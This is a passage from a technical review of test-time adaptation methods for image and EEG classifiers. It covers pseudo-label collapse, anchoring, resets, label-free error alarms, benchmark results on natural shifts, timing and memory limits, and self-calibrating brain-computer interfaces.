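The equal target did more harm when 950 of the classes never appeared. Over five passes through this stream at a low learning rate, EATA's filters alone reduced the error rate from 51.2% to 44.2%, as the network specialised in the remaining 50 classes. The error rate fell only from 51.6% to 48.7% with the equal target, but reached 42.6% with the true frequencies.

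An equal target suits an EEG calibration session, in which the arrow points left and right equally often. But someone steering a wheelchair around a long left-hand bend might imagine moving the left hand in 16 of 20 trials, and an equal target would then wrongly shift about six trials' worth of probability from left to right. A longer window would reduce the problem if left and right turns even out over an hour. On ImageNet-C, SCALAR added 10 MB of memory and no measurable time.

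### Anchoring to the original model

Anchoring limits how far pseudo-labels can move the network's parameters, without changing the labels themselves. Many methods add a penalty λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to the training objective, where θ contains the current parameters and θ₀ the original ones. *DESA-TTA* (2026) instead moves the parameters partway back toward θ₀ after each update, and moves them further back the more they have drifted. CoTTA resets a random 0.1% of the parameters to their original values at every step.

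If each update moves a parameter by the same amount s in the same direction, and the anchor then removes 1% of the parameter's distance from its original value, that distance levels off at 99s instead of growing without limit. The anchor limits useful corrections in the same way, which restricts how far the network can follow a real change.

EATA is ETA plus the anchor, which raised accuracy on the medium CCC streams from 1.1% to 35.4%. On a stream a tenth as long, where ETA had not yet collapsed, the anchor lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. It also failed to protect a Vision Transformer, a newer type of image network, which was less accurate on the medium streams with EATA (38.5%) than when frozen (42.0%). Press and colleagues report that a stronger anchor penalty didn't help.

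An anchor is useful only if the original model is still worth returning to. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) calls the neglect of this condition "blind anchoring". ResNet-50, a widely used image network, classifies 76% of clean photographs correctly but only 1.3% of the images in the hardest CCC streams. Existing methods keep pulling the adapting network towards it at full strength. The paper's own method, RMemSafe, multiplies the penalty by

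R = max(0, 1 − H / ln C),

where H is the entropy of the frozen model's predictions. R is 1 when the frozen model is certain and 0 when it gives every class the same probability. In the hardest streams R was about 0.26, which made the anchor 3.8 times weaker.

The argument is sound, but the experiments suggest that blind anchoring did little damage in these streams. RMemSafe extends ROID, an earlier method that also anchors to the original parameters. When both used the same reset scheme, RMemSafe's average error rate with ResNet-50 on CCC was 1.05 points lower than ROID's. Only about 0.04 points of that came from weakening the anchor and the other terms that depend on the frozen model. Most of the rest came from averaging each prediction with the one for the mirrored image.

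A further experiment damaged the original model with random noise. As its accuracy on clean images fell from 75% to 12%, RMemSafe's advantage grew from 0.23 to 1.17 points. But R fell only from 0.84 to 0.78, so the weaker anchor can hardly explain the growth.

R measures the frozen model's confidence, not its accuracy. In an experiment where the frozen model was confidently wrong, RMemSafe lost its advantage. With two classes, R can also be too low for a useful model. A classifier that gives its chosen class 70% on every trial, and is right 70% of the time, has an R of only 0.12, so the method would remove most of the anchor to it.

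### Periodic resets

A reset restores the original parameters and discards everything the network has learned since deployment. Errors can then accumulate only until the next reset.

Press and colleagues built CCC because earlier tests were too short to show whether adaptation remains stable. The usual test ran through 15 corruptions once, with abrupt changes between them and large differences in difficulty. In CCC, each image has two corruptions, and over the sequence one fades while the other grows. The team measured a frozen ResNet-50's accuracy on many combinations, using 463 million corrupted images, and chose sequences that keep that accuracy close to 34%, 17% or 2%. If an adapting network becomes less accurate, harder images are therefore unlikely to be the reason.

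The table shows average accuracy in per cent with ResNet-50.

| Method | Safeguard | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | – | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New normalisation statistics only | No training on predictions | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | None | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | Slowly changing copy, random restoration | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | Filters | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | Filters and anchor | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
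| RDumb | Filters and resets | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Three methods not in the table also did worse than the frozen network at every level. In total, six of the eight existing methods did worse than it on at least one level, and a seventh, EATA, did so with the Vision Transformer. The eighth only recalculates normalisation statistics.

RDumb is ETA with a full reset after every 1,000 updates, or 64,000 images. It works because ETA learns quickly and deteriorates slowly. On each of the corruptions that Press and colleagues set aside for tuning, ETA reached its highest accuracy after about 200 updates, so the network recovers soon after a reset. The exact interval mattered little once it was long enough. Accuracy on the tuning data was 46.7% with a reset every 1,000 updates and 46.4% with one every 2,000, but only 42.1% with one every 125.

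A network can still become less accurate within 1,000 updates. With another transformer, RDumb's accuracy on the hardest streams was 8.0%, below the frozen network's 9.3%.

### Resetting when predictions concentrate

A fixed schedule resets the network whether or not it is failing. Lim and colleagues propose an adaptive scheme that averages the network's raw class scores over a batch, converts the average to probabilities p, and computes Σ p log p. This value rises towards zero as the predictions concentrate on fewer classes. The scheme resets the network when the value exceeds its running average. If some classes really are more common in the stream, the running average rises too, so a constant imbalance doesn't keep triggering resets.

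The scheme usually resets only part of the network, starting with the layers nearest the output, which label errors tend to corrupt first. It resets more layers the further the value is above its average. A penalty then pulls the parameters that mattered most for earlier inputs back towards their average values from before the resets.

Lim and colleagues added both kinds of reset to ROID. The table shows accuracy in per cent on CCC.

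| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |
| With a full reset every 1,000 updates | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 |
| With adaptive, selective resets | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 |

Part of the gain on the hardest streams comes from making bad resets less harmful. The detector that triggers resets can therefore be imprecise, as long as each reset is mild. About 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by 11.6 points on average, and the network then took 214 batches to recover. The adaptive scheme's resets were harmful almost as often (38%), but they lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, and the network recovered in 32 batches. In one test, lowering the threshold so that a healthy network was reset more often even improved accuracy.

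Lim and colleagues chose their settings on a small part of a held-out stream from the hardest level, which may have favoured the scheme at that level. The results for Vision Transformers also conflict. Lim and colleagues found that adaptive resets raised ROID's accuracy on the hardest streams from 14.3% to 28.1%. In *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation*, the same combination lowered accuracy from 24.0% to 16.0%, and every method with resets did worse than ROID without them.

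That paper suggests that resetting to a badly degraded original model may do harm, but says this can't be the whole explanation, since resets helped ResNet-50, whose original model was even worse. Stream length may matter more. The paper used 50,000 images per stream, far fewer than the 7.5 million in a full CCC run, so a network without resets had much less time to collapse.

### An alarm that needs no new labels

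A reset based on concentrated predictions responds to a symptom. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, try to detect a rise in the error rate itself. Their alarm sounds when

L_t > U + ε.

U is an upper bound on the original model's error rate on source data. L_t is a lower bound on the running test error, which is the adapting model's error rate averaged over all batches up to time t. The tolerance ε is the increase in error rate the operator will accept, usually 5 percentage points in the experiments.

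An ordinary confidence limit is valid for a single check. This monitor checks after every batch, so with an ordinary limit it would eventually raise a false alarm by chance. Schirmer and colleagues therefore use a confidence sequence, whose lower limits all hold simultaneously with a chosen probability. They cap the chance of any false alarm over the whole stream at 20%.

With true labels, L_t would come from counting mistakes. Without them, the monitor flags each input whose uncertainty, 1 minus the highest predicted probability, exceeds a threshold. By simple counting,

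error rate = share flagged − share flagged but right + share unflagged but wrong.

The monitor can observe only the first term. It estimates the second from labelled source data and makes an assumption about the difference: on average over the stream, the share flagged but right is no larger than the same share in the source data plus the share unflagged but wrong. It follows that

error rate ≥ share flagged in the stream − share flagged but right in the source data.

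For example, suppose the monitor flags 45% of the new inputs, and 10% of the source examples were flagged even though the original model classified them correctly. The error rate on the new inputs is then at least 35%. If the allowance for a limited sample is 4 points, L_t is 31%. If U is 20% and ε is 5 points, the alarm sounds because L_t exceeds their sum of 25%.

The threshold has to change with the model, because methods such as Tent make every prediction more confident. After each update, the monitor runs the adapted model on 1,000 labelled source examples and chooses the threshold that best separates correct predictions from mistakes.

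Schirmer and colleagues tested the alarm with four adaptation methods. On severely noisy ImageNet photographs, it sounded within 25 steps for all four. It also detected the rise in error on portraits from yearbooks published after the training period. It did not sound on clean photographs or on newer satellite images, where the error rate stayed within the limit. A simpler monitor that treated average uncertainty as the error rate missed the rise on the yearbook portraits with every method, and raised a false alarm on clean photographs with CoTTA.

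Confident collapse is the worst case for a monitor that relies on uncertainty and uses a fixed threshold. If a network assigns every input to one class with 99.9% probability, the monitor flags nothing. The assumption still holds because no correct prediction has been flagged, but the lower bound is zero or less, so the alarm never sounds.

Adjusting the threshold avoids this if the network has also collapsed on the source examples. Almost all its predictions there are then wrong, so the best threshold is low enough to flag nearly everything. This probably explains why the alarm worked when the team made Tent collapse with a very high learning rate. The assumption would fail with two equally common classes, because a collapsed classifier would still be right half the time. The monitor would then overestimate the error rate, but the alarm would be justified.

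The monitor can't detect a collapse that affects only the new inputs. If the network still classifies source examples well, the threshold doesn't change, and confident mistakes on new inputs remain below it. The EEG ensemble could fail this way because its members keep training on the source data. Schirmer and colleagues didn't test such a case, and they note that checking the assumption requires labels from the stream.

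The alarm also failed under severe shifts for methods that adapt only the network's last layer, because those methods made uncertainty almost the same for every input. Using distance to the nearest class centre instead of uncertainty gave a much tighter bound.

The running average also delays the alarm. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 10% of its first 900 inputs and 50% of those after, and the limit is 25%. Even a monitor that detected every mistake would need another 540 inputs before the average crossed the limit. Small calibration sets make the alarm harder to trigger. With 144 labelled trials, U is at least 11 points above the measured error rate, so a two-class system with a 20% error rate would need a lower bound of more than 36% to trigger the alarm.

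### Asking for a few true labels

No rule that relies on the model's own predictions can prevent all confident mistakes, but an occasional true label can correct one. *WISE-ATTA* (Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer, 2026) addresses when to request these labels. Its method receives images in batches of 64 and may request one label in a fixed fraction r of the batches.

The method requests a label when an unusually large number of a batch's predictions are confident compared with recent batches. The aim is to add a correction while the network is stable enough to learn from it. Within the chosen batch, the method picks the image on which the network's prediction differs most from that of a slowly changing copy of itself. It relaxes the criterion for choosing batches if it has requested too few labels to meet the planned rate, and tightens it if it has requested too many.

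Even a few labels clearly helped. Requesting one label for every 320 images (r = 0.2) lowered a ResNet-50's error rate on artistic renditions of objects from 58.0% to 53.9%, and a Vision Transformer's on sketches from 66.8% to 59.1%. At r = 0.6, the results were nearly as good as with one label in every batch.

Most of this benefit comes from having any labels at all. With one label for every two batches, the complete method was on average 0.4 points better with ResNet-50 and 1.1 points better with the transformer, across three image collections, than an earlier method that spread its label requests evenly. Huzaifa and colleagues also found that performance gets much worse when the labels arrive late, because the network has changed in the meantime.

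A brain-computer interface can't easily get a label for an earlier trial, but it can insert a new trial with a known label by showing the user an arrow as a cue. The system would then choose when to collect a label, but not which existing recording to label.

### Safeguards for a growing ensemble

Resets transfer most directly to ensembles, because deleting every member added after the first restores the original classifier exactly. An engineer can also remove a single suspect member, but in the EEG algorithm removing it isn't enough, because the pseudo-labels it was trained on remain in the pool.

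The system should record the round in which each pseudo-label entered the pool. If a round looks suspect, the system can delete the labels from that round and all later ones, along with every ensemble member trained on them. It can then relabel the affected trials using the remaining pool. Linear classifiers train quickly on a few hundred trials, so a false alarm would waste little time.

When the true classes are balanced, an ensemble member that predicts one class much more often than the others may be unreliable. If left and right are equally likely on each trial, an unbiased classifier gives the same answer on 15 or more of 20 trials only about 4% of the time. During free use, the user may really want to turn left 15 times, so the same count is much weaker evidence of a bias.

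The system could balance the trials that join the pool by accepting equal numbers of the most reliable "left" and "right" trials in each round. This has the same risk as SCALAR if the user favours one side. The risk-monitoring alarm makes no assumptions about how a model adapts, so it can monitor the ensemble's combined output. It would need labelled trials that no ensemble member trained on, and these are scarce after a short calibration session.

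Anchoring transfers poorly to voting ensembles. An engineer could reserve a fixed share of the vote for the first classifier, but with two classes, that classifier can outvote the later members when they all agree only if its share exceeds one half. Its vote would then determine the result of every trial, and the ensemble would behave like the frozen model. A smaller share can change the result only when the later members disagree with one another.

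A few cued trials would give better evidence for removing a member. Suppose the interface inserts 20 after an alarm, and the newest member and the first classifier disagree on ten of them. If the first classifier is right on nine or more of those ten, the system could delete the newest member and its pseudo-labels, because this would happen only about 1% of the time if the two were equally accurate on such trials. The system could then also add the 20 cued trials to the pool as correctly labelled examples of the new conditions.

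## When adaptation helps and when it harms

Adapting a classifier is worth the risk only if the adapted version makes fewer mistakes than the frozen one on the inputs it receives. It usually does on artificially damaged photographs, often by a wide margin. The results are much less favourable for natural changes, such as a new hospital or a different camera.

### Damaged images in 75 conditions

Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, compared a frozen network with three ways of adapting it on CIFAR-10-C, a collection of small damaged images. They tested 15 kinds of damage at five severity levels, with 10,000 images in each of the 75 conditions, and restarted every method from the original network for each condition. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

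| Method | Mildest damage | Worst damage | Average gain over 75 conditions | Conditions worse than frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 86.90 | 56.49 | – | – |
| New normalisation statistics only | 90.37 | 79.56 | 12.17 | 7 |
| Tent (entropy minimisation) | 90.87 | 81.42 | 13.29 | 6 |
| EATA | 90.41 | 79.69 | 12.25 | 7 |

Every method did worse than the frozen network in a few conditions. Nearly all of these were slight changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the frozen network was already at least 90% accurate. Tent lowered accuracy by 1.14 points under the slightest change in brightness, but raised it from 27% to 67% under the heaviest impulse noise.

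Whether Tent helps overall depends on how often conditions are bad. Suppose every image from a camera is like either one with the slightest brightness change or the average one at the worst severity, where Tent gained 24.9 points. Tent then helps overall if more than about 4% of the images are of the second kind, provided that adapting to one kind doesn't make the network worse on the other.

### What normalisation contributes

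Recomputing normalisation statistics accounts for 12.17 of Tent's 13.29 points, and it needs no pseudo-labels. Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which transform each internal feature x into

γ(x − μ)/σ + β.

A frozen network's normalisation layer uses a mean μ and standard deviation σ stored during training, along with a learned scale γ and offset β. Suppose the stored mean and standard deviation are 5 and 2, and noise raises the feature's mean to 8 and its standard deviation to 4. A value of 8 is now average, but the layer standardises it to 1.5, as if it were unusually high. Using the new batch's mean and standard deviation, the layer would standardise it to 0. This correction resembles the recentring that may explain much of CSE-UAEL's gain on EEG.

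Tent makes the same correction and then adjusts γ and β to lower the entropy of the predictions. This adjustment added only 1.1 points on average. Guha Majumdar and Saha caution that the methods' confidence intervals overlap. But the methods classified the same images, so a paired comparison would be more informative. Tent also had the highest average at all five severities.

EATA's accuracy differed from that of the statistics-only method by just 0.09 points on average, likely because its similarity filter suits only tasks with many classes. With ten classes, the filter probably rejects almost all inputs after the first batch. EATA therefore hardly adapts, which is partly why it looks safe in this study.

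Statistics from small batches are noisy. In a further test on six kinds of damage, the statistics-only method was 82.3% accurate with 32 images per batch and 83.6% with 512. Tent was most accurate at 128 (85.1%) and slightly worse at 512 (84.8%), perhaps because larger batches mean fewer updates for the same number of images. None of the methods collapsed over a stream of 256 batches, but that is only about a quarter of RDumb's interval between resets, too short to show much about long deployments.

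### Streams in which neighbours share a class

These gains depend on batches that contain a random mixture of classes. In a video, consecutive frames usually show the same object. If a batch consists of 64 frames of one dog, the batch's average features are that dog's features, and subtracting them removes much of what distinguishes a dog from a cat.

*ADVMEM* (Alhuwaider, Alfarra and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated the effect on CIFAR-10-C, where the frozen network's error rate was 44.1%. When images of the same class tended to arrive together, five of the six adaptive methods tested had error rates of about 75%, including the one that only recomputes statistics. The sixth, RoTTA, adapts on a memory that it keeps balanced across the predicted classes, and its error rate was 27.6%. When the team also duplicated images within each batch to imitate a video clip, RoTTA's error rate rose to 66.8%,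 and all six methods did worse than the frozen network.

They then built a test from real video, using over 220,000 cropped images of more than 23,000 tracked objects, and artificially damaged the images. With the frames shuffled, the frozen network misclassified 62.4% of them. SHOT-IM, which favours predictions that are confident individually and evenly spread over the classes, reduced this to 39.3%. With each object's frames in their original order, SHOT-IM's error rate rose to nearly 95%, and RoTTA's was around 50%. They had tuned each method extensively, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the failure. One problem with a balanced memory is that it starts out empty. Filling it beforehand with synthetic noise images covering a range of classes improved several methods considerably.

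### Natural shifts with extra unlabelled data

WILDS is a collection of datasets whose training and test data come from different hospitals, cameras, countries or users. In *Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of its ten datasets and tested whether existing methods could benefit from them. These methods learn from both labelled and unlabelled data before deployment, so they have more time and information than a classifier that adapts during use.

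The table compares some of these methods with ordinary training on the labelled data alone. All scores are for the new conditions, and higher is better. Pseudo-Label updates its labels with every batch. Noisy Student labels data only after fully training a model, then trains another model on the result, and repeats this a few times. In the last column, the network first learns from unlabelled data through a separate task, such as filling in missing words, and then trains on the labelled data.

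| Task | Measure | Labelled data only | Pseudo-Label | Noisy Student | Pre-training on unlabelled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, new hospital | Accuracy | 82.0 | 67.7 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
| Land use, later satellite images | Worst region's accuracy | 34.8 | 33.7 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| Animals, new camera locations | F1 | 32.2 | 30.3 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Wealth, new countries | Correlation | 0.49 | – | 0.42 | 0.45 |
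| Wheat heads, new fields | Accuracy | 50.5 | 42.7 | 49.3 | – |
| Activity of new molecules | Average precision | 28.3 | 19.7 | 27.5 | – |
| Toxic comments | Worst group's accuracy | 66.6 | 66.9 | – | 65.7 |
| Product reviews, new users | 10th-percentile accuracy | 54.2 | 52.3 | – | 53.9 |

Only the first two tasks show clear gains. Pseudo-Label did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven tasks where it applied, and its 0.3-point gain on the seventh is well within the variation between training runs. CORAL and DANN, which try to make the features of old and new data indistinguishable, didn't beat ordinary training on any dataset. Most of these methods had worked on an older test of adapting from photographs to sketches, and Sagawa and colleagues repeated that test to check that their versions of the methods were sound.

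Some tasks had a lot of room for improvement. Training with true labels for the "unlabelled" satellite images raised accuracy in the worst region to 58.7%, and true labels for the extra animal pictures raised F1 to 44.0. On the two text tasks, true labels added only two or three points, so no method of guessing labels was likely to help much.

How often a method renews its pseudo-labels may matter. FixMatch, which also relabels with every batch, scored 71.0% on the tumour images. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constant relabelling hurts, and with it a half-trained network supplies the first labels. Randomly changing the colours and shapes of the labelled training images raised the baseline on this task from 70.8% to 82.0%. Noisy Student then added a smaller gain using 600,000 unlabelled images from the new hospital.

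### Hospitals and scanners

More recent clinical tests also show small average effects. Bahumanya, Harshith and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Stability of Test-Time Adaptation in Computational Pathology*, applied 16 adaptation methods to five networks that classify tissue images from hospitals or patient groups not in the training data. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), which for two classes is the probability that the network gives a random tumour image a higher tumour score than a random normal one. No method raised the AUC by more than 0.001 on average. Most barely changed it, and T3A lowered it by 0.134.

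Nielen and colleagues found larger effects for at least some methods on images from the same group of hospitals. The difference may be partly due to what they measured. A network that labels 85% of images "normal" when half show tumours has poor balanced accuracy, but its AUC can still be perfect if every tumour image scores above every normal one. Moving the decision threshold corrects the accuracy without changing the AUC.

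In tests on four kinds of medical image, Tent raised average balanced accuracy by 0.8 points with one network and 0.2 with another. But on a substantial share of the hospital pairs, its accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

The proposed remedy, DSBR, divides each input's entropy loss by K·P, where K is the number of classes and P is the share of recent predictions that went to the same class. With 85% of predictions "normal" and 15% "tumour", a normal prediction gets a weight of 0.59 and a tumour prediction 3.33, so each class has half the total influence. This weighting raised accuracy on the hospital images from 87.4% to 96.5%. Like the balancing methods described earlier, DSBR assumes that the classes are about equally common. On three-class brain scans, it gained 1.1 points with one network and lost 0.7 with the other.

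Bahumanya and colleagues also looked for damage that a measure like AUC would not detect. In 54 of their 2,958 runs, AUC changed by less than 0.02 while calibration error, the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, rose by more than 0.05. All but three of these runs used LAME or T3A, which leave the network unchanged and alter only how its features are turned into predictions. This loss of calibration would also make any confidence filter or alarm that uses those predictions less reliable.

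The pattern also holds for outlining organs and lesions in medical images. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods* (2025) covers 20 methods and seven types of image, from ultrasound to chest X-rays, and reports that several perform much worse when the hospital or device changes greatly.

### Faces from different collections

Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) trained networks to recognise seven emotions in one collection of photographs and tested them on another (*Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*). The collections differ in how people gathered and labelled the pictures, and in who appears in them. SHOT combines the SHOT-IM objective with pseudo-labels based on class averages. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the twelve combinations.

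| Training and test collections | Frozen | Tent | SHOT | T3A | CoTTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAF-DB, RAF-DB (no shift) | 92.9 | 92.7 | 69.7 | 91.9 | 91.4 |
| AffectNet, RAF-DB | 72.2 | 74.8 | 70.5 | 74.3 | 66.6 |
| AffectNet, FERPlus | 58.8 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 66.3 | 57.6 |
| FERPlus, AffectNet | 41.8 | 39.7 | 53.2 | 43.2 | 40.0 |
| FERPlus, RAF-DB | 81.0 | 80.4 | 67.1 | 79.8 | 73.7 |

SHOT produced both the largest gain, 11.3 points, and the largest losses, including one of 23.2 points where there was no shift. In the nine combinations with a shift, Tent helped in five and harmed in four. CoTTA did worse than the frozen network in all nine.

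SHOT improved performance in all three transfers to AffectNet and reduced it in all six transfers to the other two collections. Turnbull and colleagues link the gains to noisy labels in AffectNet, but class balance may also explain them. SHOT pushes its predictions towards equal numbers in every class. AffectNet's standard test images are spread evenly over the emotions, while happy and neutral faces dominate the other collections.

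They also measured how similar the collections' features were and suggested using such a score to choose a method. But the score for a pair of collections is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict how a method's effect changes when the old and new data are swapped. Between AffectNet and FERPlus, SHOT gained 11.3 points in one direction and lost 0.3 in the other, while T3A gained 1.4 and 7.5 respectively.

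The kind of change probably matters more than its size. *Evaluating Continual Test-Time Adaptation for Contextual and Semantic Domain Shifts* compares changes of surroundings, such as a move from indoors to outdoors, with changes from photographs to sketches, clip art and paintings. Adaptation worked better for changes of surroundings, and recomputing normalisation statistics was the most reliable method overall.

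### Large pretrained models

Starting with a larger, more general model doesn't determine whether adaptation helps or harms. The vision-language model CLIP averages 57.20% accuracy on four natural variations of ImageNet, according to *Backpropagation-Free Test-Time Adaptation via Probabilistic Gaussian Alignment* (2025). Test-time prompt tuning raises this average to 60.81%, with gains of between 1.9 and 7.0 points on each variation. For each image, it adjusts the text that accompanies the class names until predictions for different crops of the image become more confident and consistent. It discards the adjustment before the next image, so errors can't accumulate.

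Continual adaptation works less well for models that learned general image features without labels. Han, Park and colleagues (2025), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models*, classified images by comparing such features with the average features of each class. These models were less accurate on the original task than ones trained for it, so their pseudo-labels were worse. They also made more serious errors at the same level of entropy, so confidence was a less reliable sign of correctness. Neither entropy minimisation nor training on pseudo-labels from a slowly changing copy of the model improved them.

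The team's own method did improve results. It keeps the new features close to the original ones and treats two images as similar if their few most probable classes overlap, which is less demanding than requiring the top prediction to be right.

### When adaptation takes too long

Most comparisons pause the stream while a method adapts, so being slow does not raise a method's error rate. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* (Alfarra, Itani and colleagues, 2023) keeps the stream moving. If a method takes three times as long as the stream allows, it can adapt to only one batch in three, and a model without further adaptation classifies the rest. The table shows error rates in per cent on ImageNet-C. In the last column, the device can run only one model, so inputs that arrive while that model is busy are classified by random guess.

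| Method | Stream waits | Stream keeps moving | Only one model can run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| New normalisation statistics (BN) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 | 89.7 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 | 87.0 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 | 92.6 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 | 85.3 |

SAR drops from second best to fourth when inputs keep arriving while it adapts. With only one model, every method that updates the network by gradient steps performs worse than the frozen network, while recomputing statistics still helps because it adds almost no time. Alfarra and colleagues also found that when many kinds of damage followed one another without a reset, methods that train on every input did better if their slowness forced them to skip some batches, presumably because they made fewer bad updates.

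Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, measured time in milliseconds and considered three kinds of pressure: deadlines, predictions that lose value with delay, and a fixed total budget for adaptation. For deadlines, they score a method by

share of batches served × accuracy on those batches.

On ImageNet-C, when batches arrived about as fast as the frozen model could process them, ETA reached only 41% of the batches. It correctly classified 45.6% of the images in those batches, so its score was 18.7%, barely above the frozen model's 18.2%. Recomputing statistics correctly classified only 31.7% of the images it reached, but it reached 97% of the batches and scored 30.8%.

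Without time limits, a method called CMF was the most accurate on ten of the 15 kinds of damage. In 240 timed tests, it came first only 29 times and did worse than the frozen model 79 times. ETA, which never came first without time limits, came first in 103. When the stream was slow enough that the frozen model needed only a quarter of the time between batches, the methods ranked almost the same as without limits. A motor-imagery interface with several seconds per trial has that much time, unlike a device that handles dozens of video feeds.

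Stopping adaptation can also do harm. In their budget tests, Sreeram and colleagues let each method adapt for one second in total and then froze the network. Five of the six gradient-based methods fell to 0.1% accuracy, no better than guessing among 1,000 classes. They had processed about 20 batches or fewer, too few to give usable normalisation statistics for a network that no longer recomputed them. SHOT-IM kept the original statistics and stayed at 32.2%. Switching adaptation off is therefore safe only if the engineer also restores a state that works without it.

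### Small devices and few inputs

In *BoTTA*, Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025) also froze the network after adapting it, because a phone or small camera may be able to adapt only occasionally, for example while charging. They adapted the network to a limited set of unlabelled images, then tested the frozen network on a larger set with the same kind of damage.

On CIFAR-10-C with heavy noise, the original network was 26.9% accurate. SHOT raised this to 37.1% with 128 images and to about 74% with 8,192. Tent needed more than 512 images to help, and reached 46.2% with 8,192. An EEG user's session of 144 trials would be near the low end of these sample sizes, although a simple linear classifier has far fewer parameters to adjust.

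The adaptation images don't have to include every class. When SHOT adapted to only two of the ten classes, its accuracy on all ten still rose to 57.4%, since noise affects every class in similar ways. Mixing several kinds of damage in the adaptation set was more harmful. No method then clearly improved on the original network on CIFAR-10-C, and SHOT often made it worse. Danilowski and colleagues think SHOT's grouping step treats differences between kinds of damage as differences between classes. A phone that collects pictures in fog, rain and sunshine before adapting would create this kind of mixture.

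Memory limits can also rule out a method. On a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, SHOT's peak memory use was only 8% above the original network's. For the much larger network in the facial-expression study, Tent and similar methods raised memory use from 3.6 GB to between 9 and 10 GB. CoTTA needed 19 GB and took 54 times as long per batch as the frozen model.

### Choosing settings without labels

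Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, the number of updates or a confidence threshold. Researchers can choose values by comparing accuracy on labelled data, which an engineer without labels can't do. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested ten methods on a range of shifts. Danilowski and colleagues summarise the three main problems it found as sensitivity to settings, dependence on the starting model and limited robustness to different shifts.

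Accuracy on the source data is a misleading guide to choosing an adaptation method. On the tumour images in WILDS, Pseudo-Label and FixMatch were both slightly more accurate than ordinary training at the original hospitals (91.3% against 90.6%). At the new hospital, they were 14 and 11 points less accurate than ordinary training, respectively.

A better substitute is labelled data from a different shift. Sagawa and colleagues chose all their settings this way, using labels from conditions that appear in neither the training data nor the final test. An engineer with labelled images from four hospitals could train on three and treat the fourth as new. Such a test shows how a method behaves under one real change, but the next change may be different. The failures of Pseudo-Label and FixMatch occurred even though the team had tuned both methods this way.

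The point at which to stop adapting must also be chosen. In BoTTA, SHOT's accuracy with a transformer rose to 80% after 4,096 images, then fell to 72% after 8,192. Nothing in the unlabelled images marked the best stopping point, and Danilowski and colleagues kept the last version of each network. Testing a method on the same images it has just adapted to would overstate its accuracy. After adapting to 128 noisy images, SHOT scored 45.3% on those images but 37.1% on the larger set.

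Entropy is even less suitable for choosing settings, because collapse can bring it close to its minimum. When labels are unavailable, it is probably best to use one method with cautious settings fixed in advance, and to prefer methods with few settings. Recomputing normalisation statistics has almost no settings apart from the batch size.

### Labels with outside information

Some implanted brain-computer interfaces have adapted to their own output for long periods without losing accuracy. Their electrodes record individual neurons or small groups of neurons inside the brain, and the signals drift from day to day, for instance because an electrode moves slightly and picks up different cells.

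*Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Fan, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) reports a test with a man with paralysis who wrote by imagining the movements of handwriting. A decoder turned his brain signals into letters, and a language model corrected the text. The system then retrained the decoder on those signals, using the corrected text as labels, so he never had to stop for calibration. The decoder's accuracy stayed stable over 403 days, averaging 93.84%. The result comes from one person, but the test covered a far longer period than any of the EEG tests.

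The labels come from the system's own output, so in that sense they are pseudo-labels. But the language model contributes knowledge of which letters and words usually follow one another, and the brain signals play no part in that knowledge. Suppose the decoder gives a letter a probability of 0.6 of being "m" and 0.4 of being "n", and the rest of the sentence reads "I wa_t to go home". A language model might put the probability of "n" at 0.99. If the decoder treats the two letters as equally common beforehand, the combined odds for "n" are

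(0.4 × 0.99) / (0.6 × 0.01) = 66 to 1.

The system then trains on "n", exactly where the decoder was wrong. Ordinary self-training would have trained it on "m" and strengthened the mistake.

When a language model corrects the decoder's output, it may replace an unusual surname with a common word. If the output is too garbled, it may produce a fluent sentence that the user never intended. The correction works best when the decoder gets most letters right, so frequent small updates are safer than a single update after months of drift.

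The letter a user selects can also provide outside information about what they intended. In *Virtual typing by people with tetraplegia using a self-calibrating intracortical brain-computer interface* (2015), Jarosiewicz, Sarma and colleagues let people with paralysis type by moving a cursor to letters on a screen and clicking. Once a user had selected a letter, the software assumed that they had been aiming at it all along. If the cursor first moved left and then right to reach the letter, the software labelled the early signals "right" as well. Together with two corrections for drifting signals, this relabelling kept control steady over hours to days of typing at the user's own pace.

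A left-or-right EEG interface has no such context if each trial is an isolated choice. If the same choices moved the user through a menu of letters, the system could use the finished word to identify which earlier choices were probably mistakes and correct their labels before retraining, even without a better classifier.

### What to check before switching adaptation on

An engineer can check most of the relevant conditions with the frozen model and a sample of new inputs:

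- **Room for improvement.** A few dozen labelled inputs from the new conditions are enough to tell a classifier that is still 90% accurate from one that has fallen to 60%. In the first case, adaptation has little to add and may do harm.
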